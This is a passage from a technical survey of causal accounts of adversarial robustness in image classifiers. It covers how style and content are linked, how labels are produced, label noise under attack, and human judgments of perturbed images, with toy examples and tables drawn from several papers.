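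Withstanding small perturbations does not imply a low style-intervention risk, as the cut-off classifier for X = C + S showed.

### Predicting from inferred content

The generative models infer the causes of an image from the image itself. If the content is recoverable and the inference is correct, the prediction depends only on content, so it is counterfactually invariant. When the content is uncertain, whether the prediction is invariant depends on how the method handles that uncertainty.

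A classifier that uses Bayes' rule weights each possible explanation of an image by how common it is. In X = C + S, the image 1 can come from content 1 with style 0 or from content 0 with style 1. The first is nine times as common, so the classifier outputs 1. *CausalDiff* searches for the content and style that make the image most probable, without accounting for how common they are. Both explanations fit the image 1 perfectly, so an ideal version of this search has to break a tie. If it does so with a fair coin toss, it is exactly the classifier with the best worst-case performance under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1).

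Zhang, Zhang and Li simplify their use of Bayes' rule in deep CAMA by inferring the manipulation M from the image alone and using that value for every candidate label. This treats the label as uninformative about M once the image is known, although they acknowledge that their causal graph doesn't imply this. For the image 1, the label completely determines the style. The simplification leaves out the same dependence to which *CausalAdv* attributes adversarial vulnerability.

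However, because the part of the model that handles M is separate, they can adjust it on new images without labels and leave the parts for the label and for Z almost untouched. They reason that an intervention on M doesn't change how the label and Z affect the image. A number example shows the best that such adaptation can achieve. Under do(S = 1), a batch of images contains only 1s and 2s. The absence of 0s means that the style is always 1, so the right answer to the image 1 is now 0, and accuracy rises to 100%. No fixed rule for single images can always be right under both interventions, because the image 1 needs a different answer under each.

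| Rule for X = C + S | Natural images | do(S = 0) | do(S = 1) | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Bayes' rule, with style as common as in training | 95% | 100% | 50% | No |
| Best-fitting content and style, ties broken by a coin | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Bayes' rule, with the frequency of style re-estimated from a large batch | 95% | 100% | 100% | No |

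The last rule looks best, but it relies on information from the batch. If an attacker chooses each image's style so that every image is 1, the batch provides no such information.

Zhang, Zhang and Li make a stronger claim for measurements whose other causes are visible. In the thermometer example, the model would learn how illness and room temperature together produce a reading, and how exposure produces illness. Heating the room changes neither relation. If the model has learned both perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of illness at any room temperature, and Zhang, Zhang and Li call the model "perfectly robust" to such changes. The claim is only that the probabilities are correct, so accuracy can still fall if the new conditions make the readings less informative. It also doesn't carry over directly to images, where the model has to infer the manipulation.

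Content is inferred from the pixels, so an attacker who perturbs them can interfere with the inference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore add a step before the search for content and style. The diffusion model makes repeated small changes to the attacked image that raise its probability, which should bring it back to a nearby natural image.

Whether this restores the right content depends on how far apart the natural images are. For X = C + 2S, an ideal version of this step moves each attacked image to the nearest whole number. If the attacker can add or subtract at most 0.4, that number is always the original image, so the parity check gives the right label. With a limit of 0.6, the attacker can turn the image 1 into 1.6. The nearest natural image is then 2, which has the other content. The search for causes reconstructs 2 perfectly and gives the wrong label.

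## Dependence between content and style

If most cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, the grass predicts "cow" even before one looks at the animal. A classifier can use this link without the collider, which connects style S with the label only once the image is known. Whether a causal model contains the link depends on how it relates style to content C. Researchers have assumed that style and content are independent, that content affects style, that the label affects style or shares a cause with it, or that the way people collect images makes style and content dependent. All of these assumptions except independence can produce exactly the same dataset, but they imply that different interventions would break the link.

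### Where a link can come from

*CausalAdv* assumes that content and style are independent, in which case style alone gives no information about the label and there is no dependence for an intervention to remove. Zhang, Gong and colleagues prove that the uncorrelated estimates of content and style in their training method are also independent if the network's internal representation follows a normal distribution. But a representation that separates classes usually forms one cluster per class, and then uncorrelated estimates can still depend on each other.

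In von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, content may affect style. Their rendered pictures include hares whose colour stays close to that of the background and the lighting, as it does for some wild hares, so the kind of animal affects its colour. Style therefore gives information about the content and, through it, about the label. Setting the style by a rule that ignores content removes this dependence, but replacing the content doesn't, because the style then depends on the new content.

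Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe an augmented copy as a counterfactual, the same picture with its style generated by a new rule. That rule may still take content as an input, so style can still depend on content in the copies. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, they trained a network on pairs of copies and tried to predict both groups of variables from its output. They could predict content almost perfectly in every setting. When content caused style, the output also explained 80% of the variation in style, compared with 7% when all the variables were independent. A network can therefore learn the right content and still produce outputs that predict style. In a third setting, variables were correlated only within each group, so content could not be used to predict style, yet the output explained 37% of the variation in style. The output therefore probably contained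 some information about style beyond what content provided.

In other models, the link comes from the label or a common cause. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treats the label as a cause of the image and lets both the frequency of the labels and the appearance of each class change between domains. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen draw this model with the domain as a cause of both the label and the shift in style. Their own model keeps these arrows and adds one from the label to style. They mention classifiers that predicted gender from pictures of the iris but did worse on people without cosmetics, because the classifiers had relied largely on mascara. Gender presumably affects who wears mascara, so the label influences style here.

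Setting the style directly removes the whole link between content and style, while using photographs from a single domain removes only the part that the domain creates. The shift Δ in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's model does neither, because it adds to the style and leaves the rest of the rule that determines the style in place. If photographs of people in sunglasses are on average 20 units brighter than photographs of people without them, brightening every photograph by 30 units leaves the difference at 20. Only a shift that differs between the labels can shrink or reverse the difference, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's set of permitted distributions allows such shifts.

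Two of the three graphs in Zhang, Zhang and Li's deep CAMA paper also link the label to style, represented by the manipulable causes M.

Selection is the least studied possibility for images. The appendix to *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* gives a general example in which the label causes the features and a selection variable decides which data points enter the dataset. It contrasts this with an example in which a hidden confounder creates the dependence. Photographs could be selected by taste. If people upload pictures of cows on grass and delete pictures of cows on concrete because they look worse, both content and style affect whether a picture is kept. Whether a picture is kept is then a collider, and any dataset built from the kept pictures conditions on it. Style can therefore predict the label in the dataset even if cows are on grass and concrete equally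 often.

### A picture with two marks

A small example shows how much harm a dependence between content and style can do. Let content be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label equal the content. Each image shows a content mark, which matches the content in 75% of images, and the style itself, which matches the content in 90%. The errors of the two are independent.

When the content mark and the style mark agree, they are right about 96% of the time. When they disagree, the style mark is right three times out of four. The best classifier therefore always follows the style mark, and its accuracy is 90%. If an attacker sets the style to the opposite of the content in every picture, this classifier's accuracy falls to 0%. A classifier that reads only the content mark is 75% accurate with or without the attack.

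| Content mark | Style matches content | Best classifier follows | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy when style is always opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 50% of the time | Content mark | 75% | 75% |
| Right 75% of the time | 90% of the time | Style mark | 90% | 0% |
| Always right | 90% of the time | Content mark | 100% | 100% |

Dependence between content and style harms the best classifier only if the dependence is strong and the features that content produces in the image are noisy. If those features are noiseless, the content can be recovered from them, so the best classifier ignores style. Training can still fail to find that classifier, as Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues showed.

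The collider plays no part here. The style is visible in the picture, so anyone who has the picture already knows the style.

In this example, the best classifier follows a single style mark only if that mark is more reliable than the content mark, but several weaker style marks can together outvote the content mark. If three independent style marks, each matching the content 70% of the time, replace the single one, the best classifier follows the content mark unless all three contradict it, and it is right on about 82% of natural pictures. An attacker who can reverse any of the three still reduces its accuracy to 0%. This case is closer to the usual idea of a non-robust feature, a faint pattern that is weak evidence alone but adds up across an image.

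#### The same data from different causes

With a single style mark, each kind of link can produce the 90% match. Content could cause style through a rule that copies the content correctly nine times in ten. A common cause could be the place, a farm or a desert chosen by a coin toss, if the style always fits the place and the content fits it nine times in ten. Selection could produce the match if separate coin tosses determine content and style, and the dataset includes every picture in which they match but only one in nine of the others.

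The resulting datasets are identical, so the best classifier is the same in all of them. The differences appear when someone fixes the style or the content of every scene at +1. These are the accuracies of the classifier that follows the style mark:

| Source of the link | Style fixed in the scene | Content fixed in the scene | Style edited in the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content causes style | 50% | 90% | 50% |
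| Common cause | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Selection | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the selection row, fixing the style before the pictures are chosen doesn't remove the dependence between content and style, because the choice still favours pictures in which the two match. Nine in ten of the chosen pictures now have the content +1, and the classifier appears as accurate as before. To remove the dependence, one must either choose pictures without regard to whether content and style match or edit them after the choice. An experimenter who photographs cows on randomly chosen ground and then discards the unattractive pictures would miss the classifier's dependence on style.

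### Cutting the arrow into style

Deep CAMA's probability model leaves out any link between the label and M, because an attacker who sets M overrides whatever normally determines it. For manipulated images, this reasoning holds as long as the attacker chooses M without regard to the label. If an attacker darkens only the pictures of cows, M still depends on the label, now through the attacker's choice. Zhang, Zhang and Li leave such class-dependent manipulations to future work.

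The argument doesn't automatically extend to the training images, since nobody intervened on those. Deep CAMA assigns M = 0 to every unaltered image and treats the dataset as the result of do(M = 0). This is harmless for the handwritten digits in the main experiments, which are all centred, so their position cannot carry information about the class. Photographs differ in background and lighting, and those differences can correlate with the class. Assigning M = 0 to every photograph leaves this variation in the data without representing it in M.

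The model's remaining latent variable, Z, is independent of the label by assumption, so the model can represent an association between background and class only through the label's effect on the image. In the two-mark example, an ideal version of deep CAMA trained on natural pictures with M = 0 would learn that pictures of class +1 have a +1 style mark 90% of the time. If M stays at 0, it then classifies by the style mark under Bayes' rule, which gives 90% accuracy on natural pictures and 0% when the style is reversed. The factorised model is no more robust here than an ordinary classifier.

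If someone recorded the style of each picture, the same model could learn separately how content and style produce the marks. It could then combine the content mark with a distribution of M that ignores the label and be right 75% of the time however the style changed. Pictures with randomly chosen manipulations serve a similar purpose, because for them the arrow into M really is absent. Zhang, Zhang and Li's experiments with artificially shifted digits are an example.

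Selecting images whose style has a certain value is not quite the same as setting their style to that value. Among natural images with a −1 style mark, 90% belong to class −1. If someone sets the style mark of every image to −1, the share is 50%. Deep CAMA equates conditioning on M = 0 with intervening to set it, which is valid only if nothing affects M. The error here is limited to the class frequencies, because images with the same label and the same M have the same distribution whether M was set or observed. Reweighting the classes would correct it.

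### An attack as stronger confounding

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, attribute adversarial vulnerability entirely to dependence. In their graph, a confounder C affects both the image X and the prediction Y, and an arrow from X to Y represents the relation that a robust network should learn. Despite its label, C plays the role of style. In their example, a network recognises the digit 1 by counting vertical edges, which are easier to tamper with than the whole shape of the digit. Tang and colleagues suggest that most confounding patterns, such as local textures and small shadows, are too faint for people to see.

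They measure confounding by comparing two probabilities. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an answer when the image happens to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets the image to x, which cuts the arrow from the confounder to the image. The gap between them is the confounding effect. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. An attacker looks for a small perturbation δ that maximises the probability of a wrong answer, P(wrong | X = x + δ).
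2. A valid perturbation is too small to change what the image shows, so P(wrong | do(X = x + δ)) is the same for every permitted δ.
3. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect which δ is best. The attacker is therefore also maximising the gap between the two probabilities, which is the confounding effect.

The algebra is correct, but the second step guarantees the conclusion, because if the causal effect cannot change, any effect of a perturbation counts as confounding. For example, suppose the images are C + 2S and a classifier predicts C by rounding down and checking parity. Subtracting 0.1 from an image changes the prediction. Content and style are independent here, so the data contain no confounding, yet by this argument the attack would be a confounding effect.

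Another difficulty is that the gap depends on what Y means. If Y is the output of a trained network, it depends only on the pixels and the fixed parameters, so observing an image and setting the same image lead to the same output, and the gap is zero. If Y is the true label, the gap can be large, but it includes the information in the content as well as the style. In models where content determines the label, overwriting the pixels doesn't change the animal, so P(Y | do(X = x)) is the overall frequency of the label. For a picture whose two marks are both +1, the probability of the label +1 is 96% on observing the picture and 50% on setting it. The gap would isolate style only if the image caused the label, as when a person labels a photograph by looking at it.

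Tang and colleagues can't observe the confounder, so they look for an instrumental variable, a quantity that is independent of the confounder and affects the answer only through the image. They use masks that show different parts of the picture, imitating the way the eye sees most sharply at its centre. A linear model shows why an instrument helps. Let S be the style, which is the confounder, R the instrument, X := S + R the image and Y := X + 2S the answer, with S and R independent and of equal variance. A line fitted to X and Y has a slope of 2, although raising X by 1 raises Y by only 1. If only R changes, the change in Y divided by the change in X is 1, the true effect. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* adopts the same two conditions for an instrument.

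For photographs, the masks qualify only if features that truly identify an object change consistently from mask to mask, while adversarial patterns are local and break up. Tang and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix and acknowledge that it restricts their account to fragile confounders. A keyboard that usually appears next to a monitor is also a confounder, but they leave it out because an attacker isn't allowed to add or erase a keyboard. So the account doesn't cover much of what people ordinarily mean by a background that predicts the class.

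Some evidence that attacks target confounders comes from artificial images in which coloured blocks correlate with the class. The attacks mostly changed the colours of the blocks. By contrast, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that a deliberately added correlation increased accuracy under attack.

#### The reply from *CausalAdv*

Zhang, Gong and colleagues object in an appendix that this work rests on the strong assumption that vulnerability results from confounding. They say they need only general assumptions, such as the existence of a causal model. The three-step argument shows that their objection is fair, but they understate what *CausalAdv* requires. It assumes that content and style are independent, which rules out every link described above, and the collider also requires images that lose content in a particular way.

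Dropping the assumption that content and style are independent would help *CausalAdv* with one of its difficulties. Under that assumption, a shift in style leaves the label term, P(Y | X, s), unchanged. For example, in natural data, a picture with a content mark of −1 and a style mark of +1 has the label +1 with probability 75%. If someone sets the style by a coin toss, that probability drops to 25%. The style term stays the same, because the style is plainly visible in the picture. The label term changes, as Zhang, Gong and colleagues want, but it changes because of a link between content and style that their graph excludes.

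### Evidence on independence

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, tested how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each ImageNet class and used a segmentation model to remove everything except the object. Accuracy fell for many classes, but it fell only slightly or even rose for classes in which the object dominates the picture. They conclude that the background helps classifiers recognize some classes and misleads them on others, and that even adversarially trained networks use it.

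This is hard to reconcile with independence, under which a background carries no information about the class by itself. The test doesn't measure the dependence directly, though, because a cut-out object is an unusual image and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. With 50 photographs per class, each photograph changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, so small gains and losses could be chance. The large differences between classes are more informative, and the two-mark example suggests that they arise because a background helps when the object is hard to make out and adds nothing when the object is clear.

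Luo and colleagues also perturbed images to raise the network's confidence in the correct class. Heat maps showed that the network's sensitivity then shifted from the object to the background, which suggests that the background was an easy source of evidence for the label. Their earlier training method subtracted the background's entire contribution to the network's scores for these images. Their newer method estimates whether the background helps in each image and adjusts the subtraction accordingly.

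Keeping a helpful background conflicts with the idea that a robust classifier ignores style. Whether it is a mistake depends on the attack. Changing pixels by a few levels can't turn a meadow into a desert, so the link between animal and meadow remains useful. For a classifier used on photographs from another country, that link may not hold. The method's name implies that helpful backgrounds are causal, which obscures this difference, since the meadow doesn't make the animal a cow in either case.

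Independence also fails in learned models that appear to enforce it. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026) studies generative models that encode an image as a content code and a style code. Training usually pushes the distribution of the style code, taken over all images, towards a standard normal distribution. Bach and colleagues show that a good match does not prove that the style code contains no information about the class, although many researchers treat it as proof. Suppose the style code is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and every positive value belongs to a cat and every negative value to a dog. The match is perfect, but the style code determines the class.

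They then trained linear classifiers to read the digit from the codes of five models of handwritten digits. The classifiers were right on 74% to 100% of images, compared with 10% for guessing, even though the codes closely matched the normal distribution in nearly every model. Four of the models have one code for the whole image rather than a separate style code, and such a code should reveal the digit. The fifth does have a separate style code, and its classifier still reached 100%.

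Because of the leak, when Bach and colleagues combined the content code for a chosen digit with a random style code, an independent classifier recognised the chosen digit only 16% of the time. The model had been trained only on content and style codes from the same image, so it had learned to rely on their combination. Matching the style code to the normal distribution separately for each digit raised this to 66%, but the linear classifier could still identify the digit from the style code 43% of the time.

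The leak concerns the codes that a network learned, and the network may have put part of the content into the code labelled "style". It doesn't show that the true style of a handwritten digit depends on which digit it is. In the causal models, a latent variable can likewise depend on the label even when the model's formula treats the two as independent. Deep CAMA is exposed to this problem because it infers Z by a related method and its formula assumes that Z and the label are independent. *CausalDiff* is less exposed because it penalizes shared information.

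Removing class information from the style code would not be sufficient either. Bach and colleagues prove that drawing the codes independently reproduces the learned distribution only if four conditions hold: the style code follows its assumed distribution overall, it carries no information about the class, the content code follows its assumed distribution within each class, and the two codes are independent within each class. The last condition can fail even when the style code carries no information about the class, for instance if thick pen strokes occur only with rounded 2s and thin strokes only with angular ones.

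Their most effective fix for the digits was to drop the assumption that style is independent of content. After training, they estimated the distribution of the style code separately for each digit and sampled from that instead. The independent classifier then recognised 97% of the generated digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same method reached only 41%, compared with 88% when they reused style codes from real images.

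## How the label is produced

Every definition of an attack so far leaves the label Y unchanged, but the models differ on what produces Y. That determines which probabilities stay the same when the data change and whether an attacked image should keep its original label.

### Content, class or annotator

The label can enter the causal order at three points:

- **Content-first:** C := U_C, Y := h(C, U_Y), X := g(C, S)
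- **Class-first:** Y := U_Y, C := k(Y, U_C), X := g(C, S)
- **Annotator:** C := U_C, X := g(C, S), Y := r(X, U_Y)

*CausalAdv* and *CausalDiff* are content-first. In class-first models, Y is the object's true class. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use a class-first model, as do Zhang, Zhang and Li, although their deep CAMA omits C and lets the class affect the image directly. In the annotator model, a person assigns a class to the finished image, and r describes how they choose it.

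Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concede in a footnote that the causal direction between image and label depends on how the data were collected. If a person classifies an existing image, the image comes before the label. If researchers ask people to photograph particular objects, the label names the object and comes before the image. For handwritten digits, an experimenter may give a writer a list of digits to draw, in which case the list causes the images. If the writer chooses the digits and notes them down, the writer's intention causes both the image and the label.

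*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that this last pattern, the content-first graph, is the general one, in which hidden variables cause both image and label. If the label is a nearly perfect copy of the hidden variables, it can replace them, and the model reduces to a class-first one. If the image is a nearly perfect copy, the model reduces to one in which the image causes the label.

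Real datasets often combine several of these steps. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a dataset of house numbers was made. The number of each house determined its plate, a camera on a passing car photographed the plate, and annotators labelled the photographs, so the true class came before the image and the recorded label after it. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) likewise allows that the true class causes an image's features while the dataset's label is based on those features. For photographs of cows and camels, *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) separates the real-world process from the process in the annotator's mind. It models the real-world process because the pixels in a photograph can't cause the animal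 to be a cow.

Yao and colleagues count CIFAR among the datasets in which the label causes the image. Five of the six authors also worked on *CausalAdv*, which appeared the same year and applies a content-first graph to CIFAR-10. The data alone can't show which of the two graphs is right.

### What stays fixed when class frequencies change

Any joint distribution of content and label factorises in both directions:

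P(C) · P(Y | C) = P(Y) · P(C | Y).

With suitable noise, a content-first model, in which the content determines the label, and a class-first model, in which the label determines the content, produce the same data. For handwritten 3s and 8s, for example, the content could be a single feature, whether the strokes on the left are closed. In the content-first model, a coin toss decides whether they are closed, and the label is 8 for 90% of closed shapes and 10% of open ones. In the class-first model, a coin toss decides the digit, and writers close 90% of their 8s and 10% of their 3s. Both models give 45% closed 8s, 45% open 3s, 5% open 8s and 5% closed 3s.

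Suppose 80% of the digits in a new collection are 8s. In the class-first model, someone asked for more 8s, and people wrote each digit as before. In the content-first model, the label depends only on content, so the share of closed shapes must have risen from 50% to 87.5%.

| Probability | Original data | New data, class-first | New data, content-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is 8, given a closed shape | 90% | 97% | 90% |
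| Label is 8, given an open shape | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Shape is closed, given an 8 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Shape is closed, given a 3 | 10% | 10% | 44% |

When class frequencies change, P(C | Y) stays fixed in the class-first model, and P(Y | C) stays fixed in the content-first model. Suppose a classifier trained on the original data gives an open shape a 10% chance of being an 8. If the data are class-first, that figure is now wrong. Multiplying each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, corrects it to 31%. If the data are content-first, the 10% is still right, and the same correction would make it wrong. Deep CAMA predicts with Bayes' rule, so class frequencies are a separate term that a user could replace. *CausalDiff* predicts the label directly from content and has no such term.

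If someone closes the strokes on the paper with a pen, the label usually becomes 8 in the content-first model but doesn't change in the class-first model, because the writer's instructions came before the strokes.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* explains that if the image causes the label, the distribution of images should contain no information about which label goes with which image, so extra unlabelled images shouldn't help a classifier. In practice they usually do help, which suggests that the label causes the image. Yao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with points that form two clusters. A model can find the clusters without labels, though it can't know which class each cluster is. The benefit of unlabelled images is good evidence that true classes shape images, but little evidence about how recorded labels are produced, because the same clusters would appear if the true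 class shaped the image and an annotator then labelled the image by looking at it.

### The label of an attacked image

The adversarial distribution in *CausalAdv* pairs the perturbed image X + E with the original image's label Y. Under the content-first and class-first models, this label is correct by definition, because it describes the object and the perturbation comes later. Under the annotator model, Y is the annotator's label for the original image, so it is correct for the perturbed image only if the annotator would give both images the same label, that is, if r(X + E) = r(X).

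Suppose someone writes a 3 on request, and an attacker darkens the gaps on the left of the scanned image until it looks like an 8. The writer was asked for a 3, so the label is still 3 in the class-first model. It is also still 3 in the content-first model if C means the strokes on the paper, which the attacker can't change. But a person labeling the altered image would label it 8.

The adversarial distribution now contains a picture of an 8 with the label 3. The label is accurate about how the picture was produced, but it is a poor standard for classifiers, because a network must answer 3 to count as robust, even though every reader sees an 8. If a real 8 could produce the same picture, it would carry the label 8, and no network could classify both correctly.

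Here Zhang, Gong and colleagues rely on the premise that perturbations "make no impact on human decisions", not on their own graph. Human decisions do not appear in a graph where content causes the label, so the justification comes from the annotator model.

#### Whether people change their answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use an oracle, as Jacobsen and colleagues do. The oracle is in practice a group of people, and it can also mark an image as unlabelable. They state explicitly that the usual definition of an attack assumes the oracle gives the same answer everywhere in the ball B.

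They tested this on MNIST digits. In one example, they turned an 8 into a 3. They searched the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and found a 3. They then grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and changed only some of the clusters in the 8. One choice of clusters failed, another changed more pixels than necessary, and a third produced a convincing 3 with few changes. Across all the digits, successful changes altered an average of about 26 of an image's 784 pixels.

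That attack limits the number of changed pixels. Other versions kept the changes within a ball B, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit per pixel | Labels changed, automated attack | Labels changed, images edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

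So the old label is often wrong at a limit that researchers had used to measure robustness. One defence came with a valid proof that it classifies at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, where "correctly" means giving the old label. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the defence gave the old label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

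Adversarial training made this worse. Among the images whose label people had changed at a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. The adversarially trained network can still score well on MNIST because the digits are centred and tidy, and few natural 3s look nearly like an 8. Tramèr and colleagues also note that the number of bright pixels predicts the class 8, even when every pixel can change by 0.4. The amount of ink is presumably style, since an 8 in thin pen is still an 8. A classifier that relies on it would then be robust by the usual definition, although on the causal account relying on style should make it vulnerable.

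Shrinking the ball or choosing a better distance to define it can't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class is as hard as classifying the images. With such a distance, anyone could classify an image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

#### Small perturbations and strong networks

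Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are large. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03, and even within it a few attacked images no longer match their label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that classified 73.71% of test images correctly under a standard set of attacks. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. The researchers kept an image if two of the four named its class correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They judged the other 727 invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, so the attack had changed the image to show a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

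There were only three raters, all from the same team, and some of the pictures may have been unclear before the attack. But the raters did much better on the unattacked versions, so the perturbations caused much of the confusion.

Whether people change their answer also depends on which network is used to compute the perturbation. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) confirms that small perturbations computed from ordinary networks barely affect how people categorise a picture, but finds that those computed from adversarially trained networks affect it strongly. At the largest size tested, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. That size was ten times the limit used in training, but well below the typical distance between two natural images.

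The adversarial distribution in *CausalAdv* depends on the network's parameters θ, so the accuracy of the original labels can change during training. When the network is undefended, an annotator would agree with nearly all of them. As training makes the network more robust, its worst-case perturbations look more like real changes of content, and more of the original labels become wrong.

### Wrong labels

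Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat this mismatch as label noise, meaning that some recorded labels differ from the true ones. They assume that every image x, perturbed or not, has a true distribution of labels, P(Y | x). An attack changes the image so that its original label becomes less likely, but adversarial training keeps that label.

In the simplest example, every image in a set has one certain label, and the attack lowers that label's true probability to 1 − η and spreads the rest over the other classes. About a fraction η of the old labels is then wrong, so even a small loss of certainty, with η = 0.1, in effect mislabels a tenth of the training set.

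They also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, for attacks on an ideal classifier that outputs the true probabilities:

wrong labels ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_m / L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M − a sampling term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

Here ε is the size of the perturbation, and q is the average true probability of the recorded labels before the attack. L limits how steeply the true probability can change, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of the true probability near the image. For small ε, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every image fully determines its label, q is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

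The label-noise argument depends on an assumption about labelling that the paper doesn't state in causal terms. If Y is the class of the photographed object, the original label remains correct when the image is altered, so there is no noise. Noise appears only if the pixels determine the correct label, as when an annotator assigns it by looking at the image.

Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the original labels and trained an ordinary network on the result. With perturbations of 16/255, the network's test error fell and then rose again during training, a typical effect of noisy labels. Training on the original images did not produce this effect, nor did training on images with random noise of up to 80/255. The contrast fits their explanation, but random noise also differs from an attack that uses the true label because it carries no information about that label.

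#### Careless and misled annotators

Labels can also be wrong before any attack. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, draw three graphs for a handwritten 5 mislabeled as a 6. In one, lighting, shadow or noise makes the 5 look like a 6 and misleads the annotator. In another, the image is clean but the annotator is careless. The last graph combines both causes.

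Careless labelling does little harm to the content-first definitions. The mistakes belong to the noise U_Y, which is unrelated to style, so style still isn't a cause of the label. The mistakes do lower the best possible accuracy, and they change the effect of attacks. An attack on a mislabelled picture pushes the network's prediction away from the wrong label and may move it towards the right one.

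A misled annotator is a bigger problem because style affects the recorded label through the image. *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (2023) uses a graph of this kind, in which the true class causes content but not style, and content, style and the image all cause the recorded label.

Suppose a dataset is half 5s and half 6s, and one in five pictures of each digit is blurred. Annotators mistake every blurred 5 for a 6 and label everything else correctly. The blurred pictures still contain enough detail for a network to tell the digits apart.

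| Classifier | Agrees with recorded labels | Agrees with true classes | True classes, if someone blurs every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the blur | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers 6 for every blurred picture | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Here the content can be determined from the image, but the best classifier for the recorded labels uses the blur. Ordinary training would therefore teach a network to rely on style, even with no collider and no dependence between content and style.

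The definition of style fails in this case because blur is a cause of the recorded label, so it counts as content by the test in *CausalDiff*. Attacks in deep CAMA have a similar problem if Y is the recorded label, because a valid manipulation must leave Y unchanged, and blurring a picture before annotation changes Y. Whether the classifier counts as robust also depends on who labels the blurred pictures. If annotators label them afresh, they call them all 6, and the classifier that relies on blur is always right.

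#### An annotator removes the collider

The annotator model also undermines the collider argument in *CausalAdv*. If the annotator decides from the image alone, the label depends only on the image and the annotator's own noise. Once the image is known, the style therefore gives no further information about the label, even if the image doesn't preserve all the content. By contrast, class-first models, which reverse the arrow between content and label, leave the path from style to label open once the image is known.

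In the earlier example X = C + S, the image 1 is ambiguous, but an annotator who sees only the image always labels it 1, and so does the best classifier. Measured against these labels, the classifier is right on every natural image and on every image under do(S = 1). When the label came from content, its accuracy under do(S = 1) was 50%. Style could still add information about the label if it reached the annotator by another route, as the direct arrow in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* allows.

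*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that if images caused labels, the link from image to label would be stable, so the existence of attacks is evidence against that view. This argument confuses the annotator's rule with the network's. An attack on the robin photograph changes the network's label but not a person's, so the annotator's rule can be stable even though the network's approximation of it is not.

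### Content that leaves the label open

Some images have no single correct label, even when labelers are careful. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected a full distribution of human labels for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. They found that ordinary classifiers don't reproduce people's uncertainty. Training on the distributions improved performance on unfamiliar test sets and made networks more robust to adversarial attacks.

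If people call a small, dim picture "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, its label will sometimes be "dog" in a dataset that records one answer per picture. Across many such pictures, the best classifier is right only 60% of the time, even without an attack. Robust accuracy counts the other 40% as failures, though they don't come from reliance on style. The toy data in *CausalDiff* can't show this problem because content determines every label.

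In the content-first model, the 60% belongs to P(Y | C), so it holds however style changes, and a classifier that outputs 60% for this content remains the best. In the class-first model, the probability also depends on how common cats and dogs are. If the 60% came from a collection with equal numbers of both, and a new collection has three dogs for every cat, the probability of "cat" falls to one third and the best answer becomes "dog", even though the lighting and background are the same. The style-intervention risk of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen covers only interventions on style, so it misses this change, although the hidden domain in their model affects the label and can cause such a change.

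## What the experiments test

Most of the papers that introduce these models report that a classifier built on the causal model withstands attacks or distribution shifts better than other classifiers. This result supports the method, but whether it also supports the causal graph depends on what the experimenters knew about their images. If they added the style themselves, they can check whether a classifier used it and whether the method prevented that. In ordinary photographs, nobody knows which latent variables are style, and a classifier can score better for reasons that the graph leaves out.

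### Planted style

#### Glasses and image quality

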